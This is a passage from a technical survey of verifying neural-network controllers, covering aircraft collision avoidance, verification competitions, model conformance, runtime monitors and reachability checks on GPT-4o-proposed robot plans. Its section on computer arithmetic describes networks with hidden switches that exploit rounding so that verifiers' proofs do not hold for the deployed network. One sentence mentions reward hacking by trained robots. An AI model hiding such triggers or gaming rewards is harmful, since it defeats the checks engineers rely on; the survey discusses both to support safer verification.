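Combining proofs loses some precision because the second proof has to cover every state in its starting set, including combinations of position and speed that the first skill never produces. Statistical guarantees also weaken as the chain grows. If each of ten skills has a 99% chance of success from any state in its starting set, the guarantee for the whole sequence is about 90%.

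### When no action meets the constraints

One objection to this approach is that the permitted set may be empty. Sometimes the cause is a physical limit. A vehicle at 2.5 before its last step needs a command of at least 3.6 but can apply at most 3, so it could miss the goal by 0.6. The constraint has to apply earlier, while the vehicle can still reach 3.1 or beyond. In other cases the requirement is too strict, as when a vehicle that can't reverse must stay in the goal forever, or when engineers demand a margin above 1.9.

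The approximations can also produce an empty set. Sun and Shoukry's method rejects a cell if every box of rules might lead to an obstacle, even if some rule within a box would avoid it. In the wheeled robot's first workspace, 400 of the 552 cells were safe and reachable, and the guarantee covers only starts in those cells.

Xu and colleagues found a case where the set was empty but the task was still possible. They started the car outside the first backward zonotope and ran an older controller, which solves an optimisation problem at each step to find a command leading into the next zonotope. It found none and failed, but their trained network reached the target from the same point. The zonotopes are inner approximations, so a car that starts outside them may still be able to reach the target. They then enlarged the starting zonotope by 10%, 20% and 30%, and all 1,000 runs at each size succeeded.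 These results are encouraging, but there is no proof that a safe command exists for starts outside the original zonotope.

Even if every state has a permitted action, there may be no continuous rule that satisfies all the constraints. For example, a robot approaching a pillar must steer left if it is slightly to the left of the pillar and right if it is slightly to the right. In the middle, it can steer either way but can't go straight. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with the robot's position, so somewhere between the two sides the output must be to go straight, and the robot hits the pillar. More training can't fix this, but a controller with a separate network for each cell can, because it can switch abruptly from left to right at the border between cells. Such switches also cause the jerky motion that Vlantis and colleagues criticise.

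## Which learned components have been verified, and where does computation give out?

Verification tools can now prove that a plan is safe when a neural network controls the system, if the network has at most a few hundred units, the system has no more than about a dozen state variables, and the plan lasts seconds or a few minutes. Beyond those limits, the tools often return no answer. Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the most studied cases, and two analyses of similar collision avoidance networks reached opposite conclusions.

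### Networks that replace a table of advisories

The US Federal Aviation Administration leads development of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu for large unmanned aircraft and ACAS sXu for small ones. Once a second, the system looks up the current encounter in a table and issues an advisory. The advisory is either a turn to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong), or "clear of conflict", which leaves the aircraft free to manoeuvre.

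The horizontal table for ACAS sXu covers 121 million situations and takes up about 2 gigabytes, too much for some small aircraft. In the 2020 paper *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks to imitate a table from an early prototype, with one network for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has five hidden layers of 30 ReLU units. Together, the networks take up 792 kilobytes and choose the same advisory as the table in 94.4% of situations.

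To find out whether the remaining differences matter, the team first checked the networks in isolation. They grouped neighbouring table entries with the same advisory into boxes and used the network verifier Marabou to test whether the network gives that advisory everywhere in the box. When it didn't, they split the box to measure how much of it passed. They sampled about 1% of the boxes for 45 of the networks. The median network passed on 99.66% of the volume and the worst on 67.03%, and every network gave a wrong advisory somewhere.

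A wrong advisory may not cause a collision, because the system issues a new one every second, so Irfan and colleagues also analysed the closed loop. They divided the possible relative positions and headings into cells, found every advisory the networks might give in each cell, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. The analysis was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells, but with 34.6 million it proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,000 feet apart. The same analysis of the original table guaranteed only 781 feet.

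These figures assume that the aircraft turns at exactly the commanded rate and the intruder doesn't turn at all. If each turn rate can be wrong by up to 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed separation falls to 819 feet with the networks and 410 with the table. At 0.2 degrees per second it falls to 475 and 280 feet, so the proof fails for both. The networks are therefore proven to tolerate a disturbance of at least 0.1 degrees per second. If the aircraft start far apart at the same altitude, the networks' guarantee is still 820 feet at 0.5 degrees per second, the largest error the team tried.

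### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that an earlier set of 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU units, was safe over a much wider range of speeds. The aircraft could fly at any constant speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at up to 1,200. They otherwise assumed ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed each advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew straight.

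Their method never analyses a network's units. It rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before running the network, so the advisory is the same throughout each grid cell and a single run finds it. The analysis then goes backwards in time:

1. Divide all the collision states into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory that led there.
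3. Run the network in every grid cell that these earlier states touch, and keep the cells where it gives that advisory.
4. Repeat until no cells remain, which rules out that collision, or until the aircraft are over 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. In that case, a path leads from a normal start to a collision.

Such a path belongs to the rounded system, so Bak and Tran ran the original networks from the same starting point, and would have refined the grid if no collision had occurred. They found real collisions within a minute. In one, the system commands a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turns it back toward that path.

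Random simulation would have found some of these failures but not the full range. In encounters at equal altitude, 1.5 million random simulations produced about 17 collisions on average, or one per 88,000 simulations. Across 150 million simulations, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward analysis found one at 882 feet per second.

When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another real collision. The proof doesn't apply to the original networks, which may behave differently between grid points, but engineers could build the rounding step into the aircraft's software so that the proof applies to the system on board.

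### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they examined different networks under different assumptions. Irfan and colleagues fixed the aircraft's speed at 186 feet per second and the intruder's at 142. Flying head-on, the two would take almost two minutes to close the 36,656 feet over which that system operates. Bak and Tran's range of speeds includes an aircraft at 100 feet per second meeting an intruder at 1,200. Flying head-on, those two would close 60,760 feet in 47 seconds.

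The speeds probably explain much of the disagreement. When Bak and Tran fixed them at 200 and 185 feet per second, they proved the rounded ACAS Xu safe in about a minute. The comparison is imperfect because the networks still differ from those for ACAS sXu, and Irfan and colleagues' proof covers networks without rounding.

The verification result can depend on what the analyst assumes about the pilot, even when the networks and starting conditions are the same. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, include a test in which an aircraft descends at 22.5 feet per second towards an intruder about 130 feet below. Nine small networks generate instructions for the pilot on how to climb or descend, and the pilot can comply with a choice of accelerations. The aircraft stays out of the collision zone for the ten seconds tested if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration,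 but enters it if the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

### Why larger problems get so much harder

Fixing the speeds also made the ACAS sXu analysis computationally feasible. Splitting them as coarsely as the original table does, into 6 values for the aircraft and 12 for the intruder, would have increased the number of cells 72-fold, from 34.6 million to about 2.5 billion.

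Part of the difficulty comes from the networks themselves. Katz and others proved in 2017 that deciding whether any input in a given region makes a ReLU network break a requirement is NP-complete, a result that Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) cite in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*. A single run of the network is enough to check a proposed input, but every known algorithm for finding such an input, or for proving that none exists, takes exponential time in the worst case.

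A benchmark in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, shows how a network can contain a hard problem. It starts from logic puzzles made of conditions such as "A or B or not C", where the task is to find values of true and false that satisfy every condition. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit

ReLU(C − A − B)

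outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. Adding one such unit for each condition counts the failures. Other units can exclude values strictly between 0 and 1, for example with the formula x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero. A program that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, and nobody knows how to do that. The benchmark's largest puzzles have 100 variables, which allow about 10³⁰ combinations.

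Trained networks are usually easier than this worst case, but the amount of splitting can grow in several ways:

- With the number of units. A network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, or about 10⁹⁰. Most can't occur, and few can occur in a small region, but smaller regions mean more regions to check.
- With the number of inputs. Cutting each input's range into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes for five inputs and a trillion for twelve.
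- With the number of steps. If every control step doubles the number of pieces, 50 steps turn one set into about 10¹⁵.

### What the yearly competitions show

VNN-COMP compares tools on neural networks by themselves. In the main track in 2025, α,β-CROWN settled the most questions, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, and NNV settled the fewest, with 1,101 in total. The questions include 186 about the ACAS Xu networks. Each of these originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

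The networks in the competition's full set of benchmarks have from about a hundred to 138 million parameters, but the tools did not necessarily solve problems across that whole range. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty, because some questions about the largest network, an image classifier, allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow all 150,528 input values to change. One benchmark tests whether a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays within a stated distance of a set of simple linear rules. A proof about rules extracted from a network needs this kind of bound to apply to the network itself.

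SobolBox, which samples inputs and so can't guarantee its "proofs", returned 55 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT returned 5 such results and CORA returned 2. Kaulen and colleagues also scored the results with a tolerance of one millionth, because rounding can make a counterexample work on one computer and fail on another. This raised the counts to 437 for SobolBox, 17 for NeuralSAT and 20 for CORA. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next competition for July 2026, so newer tools may have improved on these results.

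The ARCH-COMP category for neural network control systems tests closed loops, and in 2026 it ran four tools on 12 benchmarks. The following results are for CORA, and another tool may settle a case that CORA left open.

| System | State variables | Hidden units | Length of run | Result | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s, 50 control steps | Proved | 3.2 |
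| Wheeled vehicle | 4 | 500 | 10 s, 50 steps | Proved | 8.0 |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3 s, 30 steps | Proved | 5.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s, 50 steps | Proved | 33.4 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 128 | 6 s, 30 steps | Proved | 411.6 |
| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 128 | 6 s, 30 steps | Proved | 2.3 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s, 40 steps | Unknown | 95.0 |

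The docking spacecraft was harder to verify than the quadrotor, which has three times as many state variables, so the number of variables doesn't determine the difficulty. The docking test starts from a much larger set, with positions spread over a square 36 metres wide. Its simulated runs appeared stable, but the computed sets grew until they were useless. The two navigation networks have the same size and task, yet CORA needed about 180 times as long for the one with standard training. This supports the earlier case for training on whole sets, at least for this task.

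How much a successful proof shows also depends on the size of the starting set. CORA proved that a controller balances a pole on a moving cart for 10 seconds, or 500 control steps, but only after Sasaki and colleagues shrank the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width. The proof therefore covers about 2.6% of the original starting set.

### Proving progress without following the reachable sets

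Mandal and colleagues tried to prove that one spacecraft eventually reaches another in a version of the same docking task, but each form of reachability analysis they tried failed. They couldn't find a forward sequence of sets that ended inside the docking region, and they had trouble computing large enough sets of earlier states when they worked backward.

They also divided the states into cells and recorded which cells the spacecraft could move between in one step. To prove that the spacecraft would arrive, they had to rule out every loop and every path that left the region under study. But the analysis can join a step that ends at one point in a cell to a step that starts at a different point in the same cell, producing a path that no spacecraft could follow. Every cell had a path out of the region, and finer cells only produced longer loops.

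They made more progress with k-induction. Unlike bounded model checking, which follows runs from the permitted starts, k-induction considers k steps from an arbitrary state, so a successful proof can apply to runs of any length. Mandal and colleagues looked for a k such that after k steps at least one of these quantities has fallen by more than a small fixed amount ε:

- the distance |x| + |y| to the other spacecraft;
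- the speed |vₓ| + |vᵧ|.

Distance alone wouldn't work, because a spacecraft drifting away has to brake before it can approach. But if the distance never fell, the speed would have to keep dropping by more than ε and would eventually become negative, which is impossible. So the spacecraft must start moving closer at some point.

The original network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, took a long time to analyse and often broke this condition. The team trained a smaller one with two layers of 20 ReLU units and a reward that encouraged more direct approaches. They divided positions within 25 metres and velocities of up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis into 71 regions. The condition held in all of them, for values of k from 1 to 12. Each region took from 0.02 seconds to 72 minutes to analyse, with the longer times near the goal.

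This does not prove that the spacecraft will dock. The argument applies only while the spacecraft stays within the limits on position and speed, and the spacecraft could start to approach and then stop making progress. The team left the proof that it keeps approaching to future work.

They obtained a fuller guarantee by training a second network, called a certificate, alongside the controller. The certificate assigns a number V to each state. If V is low at every permitted start, high at every unsafe state, and falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the goal, the spacecraft must reach the goal and can never enter an unsafe state. The verifier only has to check one step from each state, so, as with k-induction, error does not build up over a long run. Any counterexample goes back into the training data. The proof does, however, require first finding a quantity that falls at each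 step.

### The difference between "unsafe" and "not proved"

CORA took about seven seconds to show that the airplane controller in the 2026 competition can let the airplane leave the permitted region. It searches for such violations by simulation, then confirms them with reachability analysis because simulations can contain numerical errors. For one of the two double-pendulum controllers, it found neither a violation nor a proof of safety. An operator might refuse to use either system, but only the airplane's controller is known to need changing, since the pendulum's may already be safe.

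A confirmed violation gives the operator a specific starting state to test and a reason to restrict the system's use or retrain the network. It doesn't show how often the system fails, which can be as rarely as one collision in 88,000 random encounters. Fixing that one run also doesn't show that no other violations remain. Bak and Tran's backward search found collisions at several combinations of speed, so a speed limit based only on their first example would have been too weak.

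"Not proved" means that the analysis did not find a proof. It isn't evidence of a defect, but the operator can't rely on the system as if it had passed. More computation may settle the question, as the finer grid did for ACAS sXu, or the operator may accept a narrower set of starting states. If neither works and a failure would be serious, the operator needs a safeguard such as the command correction described earlier.

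A failed proof can still yield a useful guarantee. Irfan and colleagues couldn't show that ACAS sXu keeps aircraft 500 feet apart with turn errors of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but they did show a separation of at least 475 feet in their model. They caution that the 25-foot shortfall may come entirely from over-approximation.

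## What does a proof about a learned component leave out?

Irfan and colleagues proved the 475-foot separation for ACAS sXu using a model of two aircraft. The result applies to real aircraft only if they move as they do in the model and their onboard computers produce the same outputs as the verified networks. Every proof about a learned component depends on assumptions like these. Engineers can test some of them well but can only partly check others.

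### When the machine doesn't move as modelled

The vehicle's model limits the disturbance to 0.1 per step, but nothing so far has justified that number. An engineer can test it by driving the vehicle and recording how far each step differs from the command. Suppose the errors range from −0.06 to 0.17. The model can't produce an error of 0.17, so she replaces its limits with the recorded ones. The plan's final positions then run from 7.82 to 9.51, and its margin falls from 0.7 to 0.49. The plan still works, and the proof now covers every error she recorded.

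A model is *reachset-conformant* if, at every time step, its reachable set contains every output the real system can produce. The real system therefore can't reach any state that the model can't reach. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that engineers can check this property only for recorded runs and can't prove it in general.

The same paper also requires the program that verifies the plan to compute sets at least as large as those of the program that tested conformance. Suppose the model's exact reachable set ends at 4.1, a rough program computes a set that ends at 4.3, and a recorded run reached 4.2. A conformance test that uses the rough program counts that run as covered. If a more accurate program then does the safety proof, its set ends at 4.1 and leaves out a position the vehicle has reached.

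*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) automates the engineer's adjustment. The program keeps the original model and searches for disturbance sets that cover every recorded run while keeping the reachable sets as small as possible. The disturbance sets then also account for the model's errors, such as a pendulum in one simulation that was 5% longer than the model assumed.

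They also show that covering each step separately may not be enough. Suppose a vehicle starts at 0 and receives the command 3 twice, and its model assumes the error is the same in both steps, between −0.1 and 0.1. The reachable sets are [2.9, 3.1] and [5.8, 6.2]. A real run that goes to 3.1 and then 5.8 lies inside both sets, but the model can't reproduce it, because an error of 0.1 in the first step would lead to 6.2 in the second. In the model, a vehicle that is past 3 after one step is always past 6 after two. This isn't true of the real vehicle, so a proof that relied on it would fail.

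A *trace-conformant* model can reproduce each whole run. In tests on a pendulum and a quadrotor, the models that were only reachset-conformant reproduced none of the new runs. Requiring trace conformance made the sets only slightly larger. A stricter condition, which also requires the model to match the internal state at every step, made the quadrotor's sets about 1.7 times as large.

The program also provides a statistical guarantee. If it adjusts d sizes to fit n recorded runs, the model covers on average at least

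1 − d/(n + 1)

of new runs. The pendulum has five adjustable sizes, so 200 runs give at least 97.5%. To have almost complete confidence in a particular model, the engineer needs about 500 runs for 95% coverage and 1,160 for 98%.

The most realistic test used recordings from a large KUKA industrial robot. With seven adjustable sizes and 200 recordings, the guaranteed average coverage was about 97%, and the reachset-conformant models covered about 98% of new recordings. But each recording lasted half a second, and the guarantee applies to the signals after the team smoothed them. The new recordings also came from the same 34 movements as the old ones, so the test gives little evidence about what happens when the robot carries a heavier load or does a different job. Lützow and colleagues say that the guarantee doesn't hold under changed operating conditions.

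Machines also change after testing, for example when a supplier replaces a part. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, recommend enlarging the disturbance set immediately, then refitting it when new measurements arrive. They also prove that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole system. If a brake system has four parts and each comes in three versions, engineers need to analyse 12 part versions instead of 81 complete systems. The team demonstrated the approach on a test bench for car brakes, including a hydraulic unit that they modelled only from its inputs and outputs.

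When a plan involves contact with objects, the model must conform to measured behavior in several modes of motion. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) models such a task as a hybrid automaton and fits its parameters and disturbance sets together to find the smallest reachable sets that contain the measurements.

### Commands that arrive late

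A model's timing assumptions can also be wrong. The closed-loop analyses described earlier assume that the network delivers every command on schedule, but on a busy computer a command may arrive late or not at all. If the vehicle misses its last command and stands still, its final position is between 5.7 and 7.3, so it is not guaranteed to reach the goal, which starts at 6.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Know the Unknowns*, argue that forbidding every missed deadline wastes computing capacity, while allowing any number makes a safety proof impossible. They favour allowing at most m misses in any K consecutive periods. Suppose the plan gives the vehicle's learned rule, u = ReLU(8 − x), two periods to finish the trip, and the computer misses the deadline in at most one of them. The vehicle then ends between 7.8 and 8.2, whichever deadline the computer misses.

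For nonlinear systems, Zhu and colleagues divide the safe states into a grid. They look for a set of starting cells from which the system stays safe for K periods under any permitted pattern of misses, and then returns to the same set. The argument then repeats, so it covers runs of any length. A separate proof must show that the computer's scheduler keeps the number of misses within the limit.

### Recomputing while the plan runs

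Some of the uncertainty disappears once the plan is under way. Suppose the vehicle starts at 0.5, receives the command 3, and turns out to be at 3.8. It has moved 0.3 too far, which violates the original proof's assumption, so that proof no longer applies. But the executive can compute new reachable sets from 3.8, this time allowing errors of up to 0.3 in each remaining step. The remaining commands add 5, so the vehicle will end between 8.2 and 9.4 and the plan can continue. The plan would tolerate errors of up to 0.6 in each of these steps.

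*Assured runtime monitoring and planning* (Yel, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) describes reachability analysis as hard to use during operation because complicated dynamics take so much computation. One solution is to compute the sets in advance and store them in a table. A car on flat ground moves the same way whatever its position and heading, so a few thousand stored sets can cover an unlimited number of situations.

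Setup and communication between programs can take longer than the analysis itself. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, describe an earlier system that connected a standard model checker to a simulated car. The checking took around 20 milliseconds, but preparing the model and passing messages between the programs took about 3 seconds. They instead built a small model checker into a robot's own program. The checker tries to prove that no suitable path around the obstacles exists, and any counterexample is a path that the robot can follow.

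*SCRAMPPI* (Srirangam, Jung and colleagues, 2026) recomputes reachable sets as a robot discovers its surroundings. The robot heads for a goal but must always be able to retreat to a safe place within a fixed time. A Hamilton-Jacobi value function, computed on a grid, identifies the set of states from which the robot can retreat in time. The planner rejects any path that leaves this set, even briefly.

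The method treats every unexplored area as an obstacle. When the robot sees more of the room, the map can only lose obstacles, so a retreat that was possible on the old map is still possible on the new one. The robot can therefore rely on the last finished calculation while the next one runs. This reasoning fails if something moves into space that the robot has already marked as free.

In hardware tests, a wheeled robot crossed a 12-metre-square area with four obstacles while staying within 1.6 seconds of a hiding place. It reached its goal in all 20 ordinary runs and hid in time in all 20 runs in which an operator gave the alarm. The whole planning loop ran about 15 times per second. In a simulation of the same kind of robot, which has three state variables, updating the value function took 0.055 seconds on average.

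The model of a car on an icy road had five state variables, and the calculation took 9.69 seconds, but the car had only 2.6 seconds to recover. The team therefore did the calculation once in advance, assuming the entire road was icy. The car completed its task in all 25 simulated trials, while a planner that didn't consider recovery succeeded in 12% of them.

Both sets of simulations left out disturbances and used the team's own value function to decide which states counted as unsafe. None of the states the method passed through were unsafe by that measure, but this is weak evidence because the planner had already used the same function to avoid such states. The hardware trials are better evidence, though 40 successes in one room don't rule out a fair number of failures elsewhere. Srirangam and colleagues say that their numerical method gives no unconditional guarantee for a physical robot.

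Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) use online reachability to ensure that a backup controller can always take over, though it may never have to. At each moment, their software checks that the backup could still bring the machine into a set of states where it can stay safe indefinitely. If the next command would rule that out, the software changes the command. They tested the method on two quadrotors that had to avoid each other.

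### A camera image has no specification

The vehicle's learned rule works only if the position sensor is accurate to within 1.9, since a larger error would use up the margin. If a neural network estimates the position from camera images, it has to be that accurate for every image the camera could take at each position. Nobody can write down that set, which includes every combination of weather, lighting, shadows and dirt on the lens. A verifier can analyse all images that differ from a given photograph by a few shades of grey per pixel, but sunsets and puddles change an image far more than that.

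Researchers have tried several substitutes for the missing specification. One is a generative network that produces an image from the machine's state and a few extra numbers, which represent conditions such as lighting. Joining this network to the controller makes one larger network that goes from state to command, which a verifier can analyse. The proof then covers only the images the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a wet runway if the generator never learned to produce images of wet tarmac.

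Another substitute is a *perception contract*, a stated limit on how wrong the estimate can be. Engineers can prove the plan safe under the contract and test the camera system against it separately, but testing can only show that the system met the contract on the images tried. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, mention both approaches and warn that simplified models like these may not match the original system.

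They use a flight simulator instead. In their example, a small aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network uses images from a wing camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centre line.

The team wanted to find every starting state from which the aircraft would leave the runway within a time limit, in the morning, in the evening and at night, under clear and overcast skies. This is a backward reachable set, except that it includes failures at any time up to the limit. They trained another neural network to approximate the set from simulated images, because a grid would have become too large as they added conditions.

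Starting from failures of the whole system identifies the images that lead to them. A large error in the estimated position may do no harm if the aircraft is in the middle of the runway and soon gets a better image, while a smaller error that persists near the edge can steer it off the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method found and handled failures better than methods based only on the network's errors or its uncertainty.

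These results can help engineers find failures, but they don't prove that the system is safe. The approximate set may miss unsafe states because a network learned it from samples, and differences between the simulator's images and real ones can make it inaccurate. It also covers only the six combinations of light and cloud that the team chose.

### Inputs that leave the assumed range

An executive can check some assumptions while the machine runs. For the vehicle, it can subtract the command from the measured movement and compare the difference with the disturbance limit. In the example above, the difference was 0.3, which is clearly over the limit.

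Measurement errors make this check less reliable. If each position reading can be wrong by 0.05, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.1. A disturbance of 0.15 could then look like 0.05 and pass, while a permitted disturbance of 0.1 could look like 0.2 and trigger a false alarm. The simplest remedy is to include the possible measurement error in the limit from the beginning and choose a plan with enough margin for it. A monitor also detects a broken assumption only after it has been broken, so the machine needs enough room to recover.

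Some assumptions are harder to monitor than others. Chandler and colleagues explicitly assume that the surroundings don't move, that the robot carries out its commands within a tolerance, and that the noise in its laser measurements has a known bound. A robot can compare its movement with its commands, but it can't easily tell that a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a wall.

Chakraborty and colleagues built a monitor for the taxiing aircraft by training a classifier on the images that had led to failures. When the classifier recognises a dangerous image, a fallback controller takes over. They use conformal prediction to guarantee the share of failures that the classifier will catch, under the usual assumption that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. The guarantee therefore no longer applies in unfamiliar conditions, which is when the aircraft most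 needs the monitor.

A monitor doesn't have to depend on the network. *ReachFlow*, a safety monitor for self-driving cars that follow a series of waypoints, works with any controller, whether a conventional program or a neural network, so engineers can keep the same monitor when they replace the controller.

### Networks that change after the proof

A proof about a neural network applies to only one set of weights, so each retrained version needs a new analysis. Chakraborty and colleagues used the failures they found to retrain the taxiing network, and they point out that retraining may introduce new kinds of failure. They recommend repeating the analysis and retraining until the network is good enough.

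Repeating a proof is easy if the first one took a few seconds, as it did for several of the earlier benchmarks. But a team that updates its network every night and needs a week for each proof will replace each network before its proof is finished. It may save work by comparing the new network with the old one. The vehicle's rule has a margin of 1.9, so if the retrained rule's command never differs from the old one by more than 1.9, the vehicle still reaches its goal on the last step. As with rules extracted from a network, the team has to prove this limit for every state the vehicle can reach.

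Correcting unsafe commands during operation avoids the need for a new proof when the network is retrained, but a retrained network that constantly needs correcting may be useless even if it is safe.

### Computer arithmetic

The proofs so far treat a network as a function of real numbers, while a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. In the common double-precision format, for example, a computer can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. The order of a calculation therefore affects the answer:

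- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gives 0.
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1.

Networks add up thousands of products, and parallel processors may add them in a different order on different machines or even in different runs.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier's bounds can hold for a network computed in exact arithmetic but fail for the deployed network. A verifier using interval arithmetic might add the numbers above in the second order. Each step is exact, so it computes an output of 1. If the robot's computer adds them in the first order, the output is 0, which lies outside the verifier's bounds. Verifying with more digits doesn't help, because the robot still computes 0.

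An attacker can exploit this. Call the sum above s, and suppose the attacker adds 5 × (1 − s) to the vehicle's rule. In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the extra term is zero and the proof still holds. On a computer that gets 0 for s, every command is 5 units too large, and the vehicle ends near 13 instead of 8. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches of this kind, and all the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs. They describe an earlier attack by Jia and Rinard (2021) that worked only when the verifier and the deployed network used different numerical precision. The newer attacks also work when the precision is the same.

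This threat mainly concerns networks from an untrusted source, since the attacker has to design the network and know something about the computer that will run it. Ordinary networks aren't completely safe either. Szász and colleagues cite research in which changing only the order of operations was enough to produce inputs that a network misclassifies. An engineer verifying a controller can treat the numerical error as part of the disturbance. A margin of 0.7 metres covers an error of a millionth of a metre, but the hidden switch shows that she can't assume the error is that small and needs a proven limit on it.

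Fixed-point arithmetic makes that limit easier to prove. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed unit, such as one thousandth. Adding these multiples gives the same answer in any order, provided the total isn't too large to store, and each multiplication has a known maximum rounding error. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising way to make proofs hold for deployed networks.

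Bak and Tran analyzed ACAS Xu by running the network at each point of a grid instead of bounding its output with formulas. If engineers did those runs on the aircraft's own computer, and that computer always added numbers in the same order, the results would include its rounding errors.

### Requirements that leave something out

The vehicle's plan provably ends between positions 6 and 10. The proof would still hold if a child were standing at position 4, because the requirement doesn't cover people on the track. Likewise, a proof that two aircraft stay 500 feet apart doesn't show that either will avoid a third. Computing reachable sets more accurately can't fix this, because the requirements people wrote are incomplete.

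Even a requirement that people have thought about can be mistranslated into logic. Manganaris and colleagues note that what it means for a system to behave "as desired" is highly ambiguous. In one of their examples, a robot must never enter a conference room while it is occupied. They write this in symbols, without brackets, as "always busy implies not in the room". By the usual convention, "always" applies only to "busy", so the formula means "if the room is always busy, the robot isn't in it at the start". A robot could walk into a meeting and still satisfy this formula, as long as the room is empty at some other time. Brackets around "busy implies not in the room" give the intended meaning. A verifier would accept either formula, but would check a different property in each case.

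Alternatives to a formal requirement have similar problems. Manganaris and colleagues point out that a robot trained with a reward can find ways to earn it without doing what its designers wanted. A formal requirement is at least exact, so other people can read and criticise it. Engineers can also test it by writing down a few runs that should clearly fail, such as one in which the robot interrupts a meeting, and checking that the formula rejects them.

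Reachable sets also help here, because they describe what the system can do regardless of the requirement. If someone later points out that the vehicle mustn't be between 3 and 5 after its first step, the engineer can check the set already computed for that step, [2.9, 4.1], and see that the plan fails the new requirement. But if the model has no variable for the child's position, the engineer can't write a requirement about her in terms of that model.

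### Plans written by large language models

A large language model can now turn a request such as "go to the kitchen and avoid the chairs" into a plan for a robot. Verifying the model itself would be extremely difficult. Language models commonly have billions of parameters, many times more than the largest network in the 2025 verification competition. They also make the specification problem worse, because nobody can define the set of all sentences that mean "go to the kitchen", and the same sentence can produce different plans.

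Only the plan has to be safe, and a plan may be just a short list of speeds and turns. Suppose a language model proposes the commands 3, 3 and 3.5 for the vehicle. The possible final positions run from 9.2 to 10.8, so the plan could overshoot. Reducing the last command to 2.5 shifts the range to 8.2 to 9.8, which is acceptable. This check doesn't depend on how the language model works.

Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, built a system of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each cycle it works as follows:

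1. GPT-4o receives the robot's position, the goal and the distances to nearby objects, and proposes the next few speeds and turning rates.
2. If the robot is near an obstacle, a program computes the reachable set for each step of the plan.
3. If any set touches an obstacle, the program calculates which changes to the commands would move the set away, and adjusts them.
4. If it can't find a safe adjustment in time, the robot falls back on the last safe plan.
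5. Otherwise, the robot carries out the first command and the cycle starts again.

Every accepted plan must end with the robot stopped in a safe place. The robot starts at rest, so it has a safe option at first, and in each later cycle it either finds a new safe plan or keeps the old one. Hafez and colleagues use this argument to prove that the robot never hits an obstacle, whatever GPT-4o proposes.

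The team had no exact model of the robots, so they drove each one around an empty area for 600 steps and used the recordings instead. At each step of a plan, the program fits a linear formula to the recordings, then enlarges the predicted set to allow for noise and for the largest difference between the formula and the recordings. A further allowance for situations that fall between the recorded ones depends on a Lipschitz constant, the limit on how quickly the outcome can change with the state and command. The team estimates this constant from the recordings too. If the robot later drives onto a slippery patch that the recordings don't include, the estimate may be too low, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

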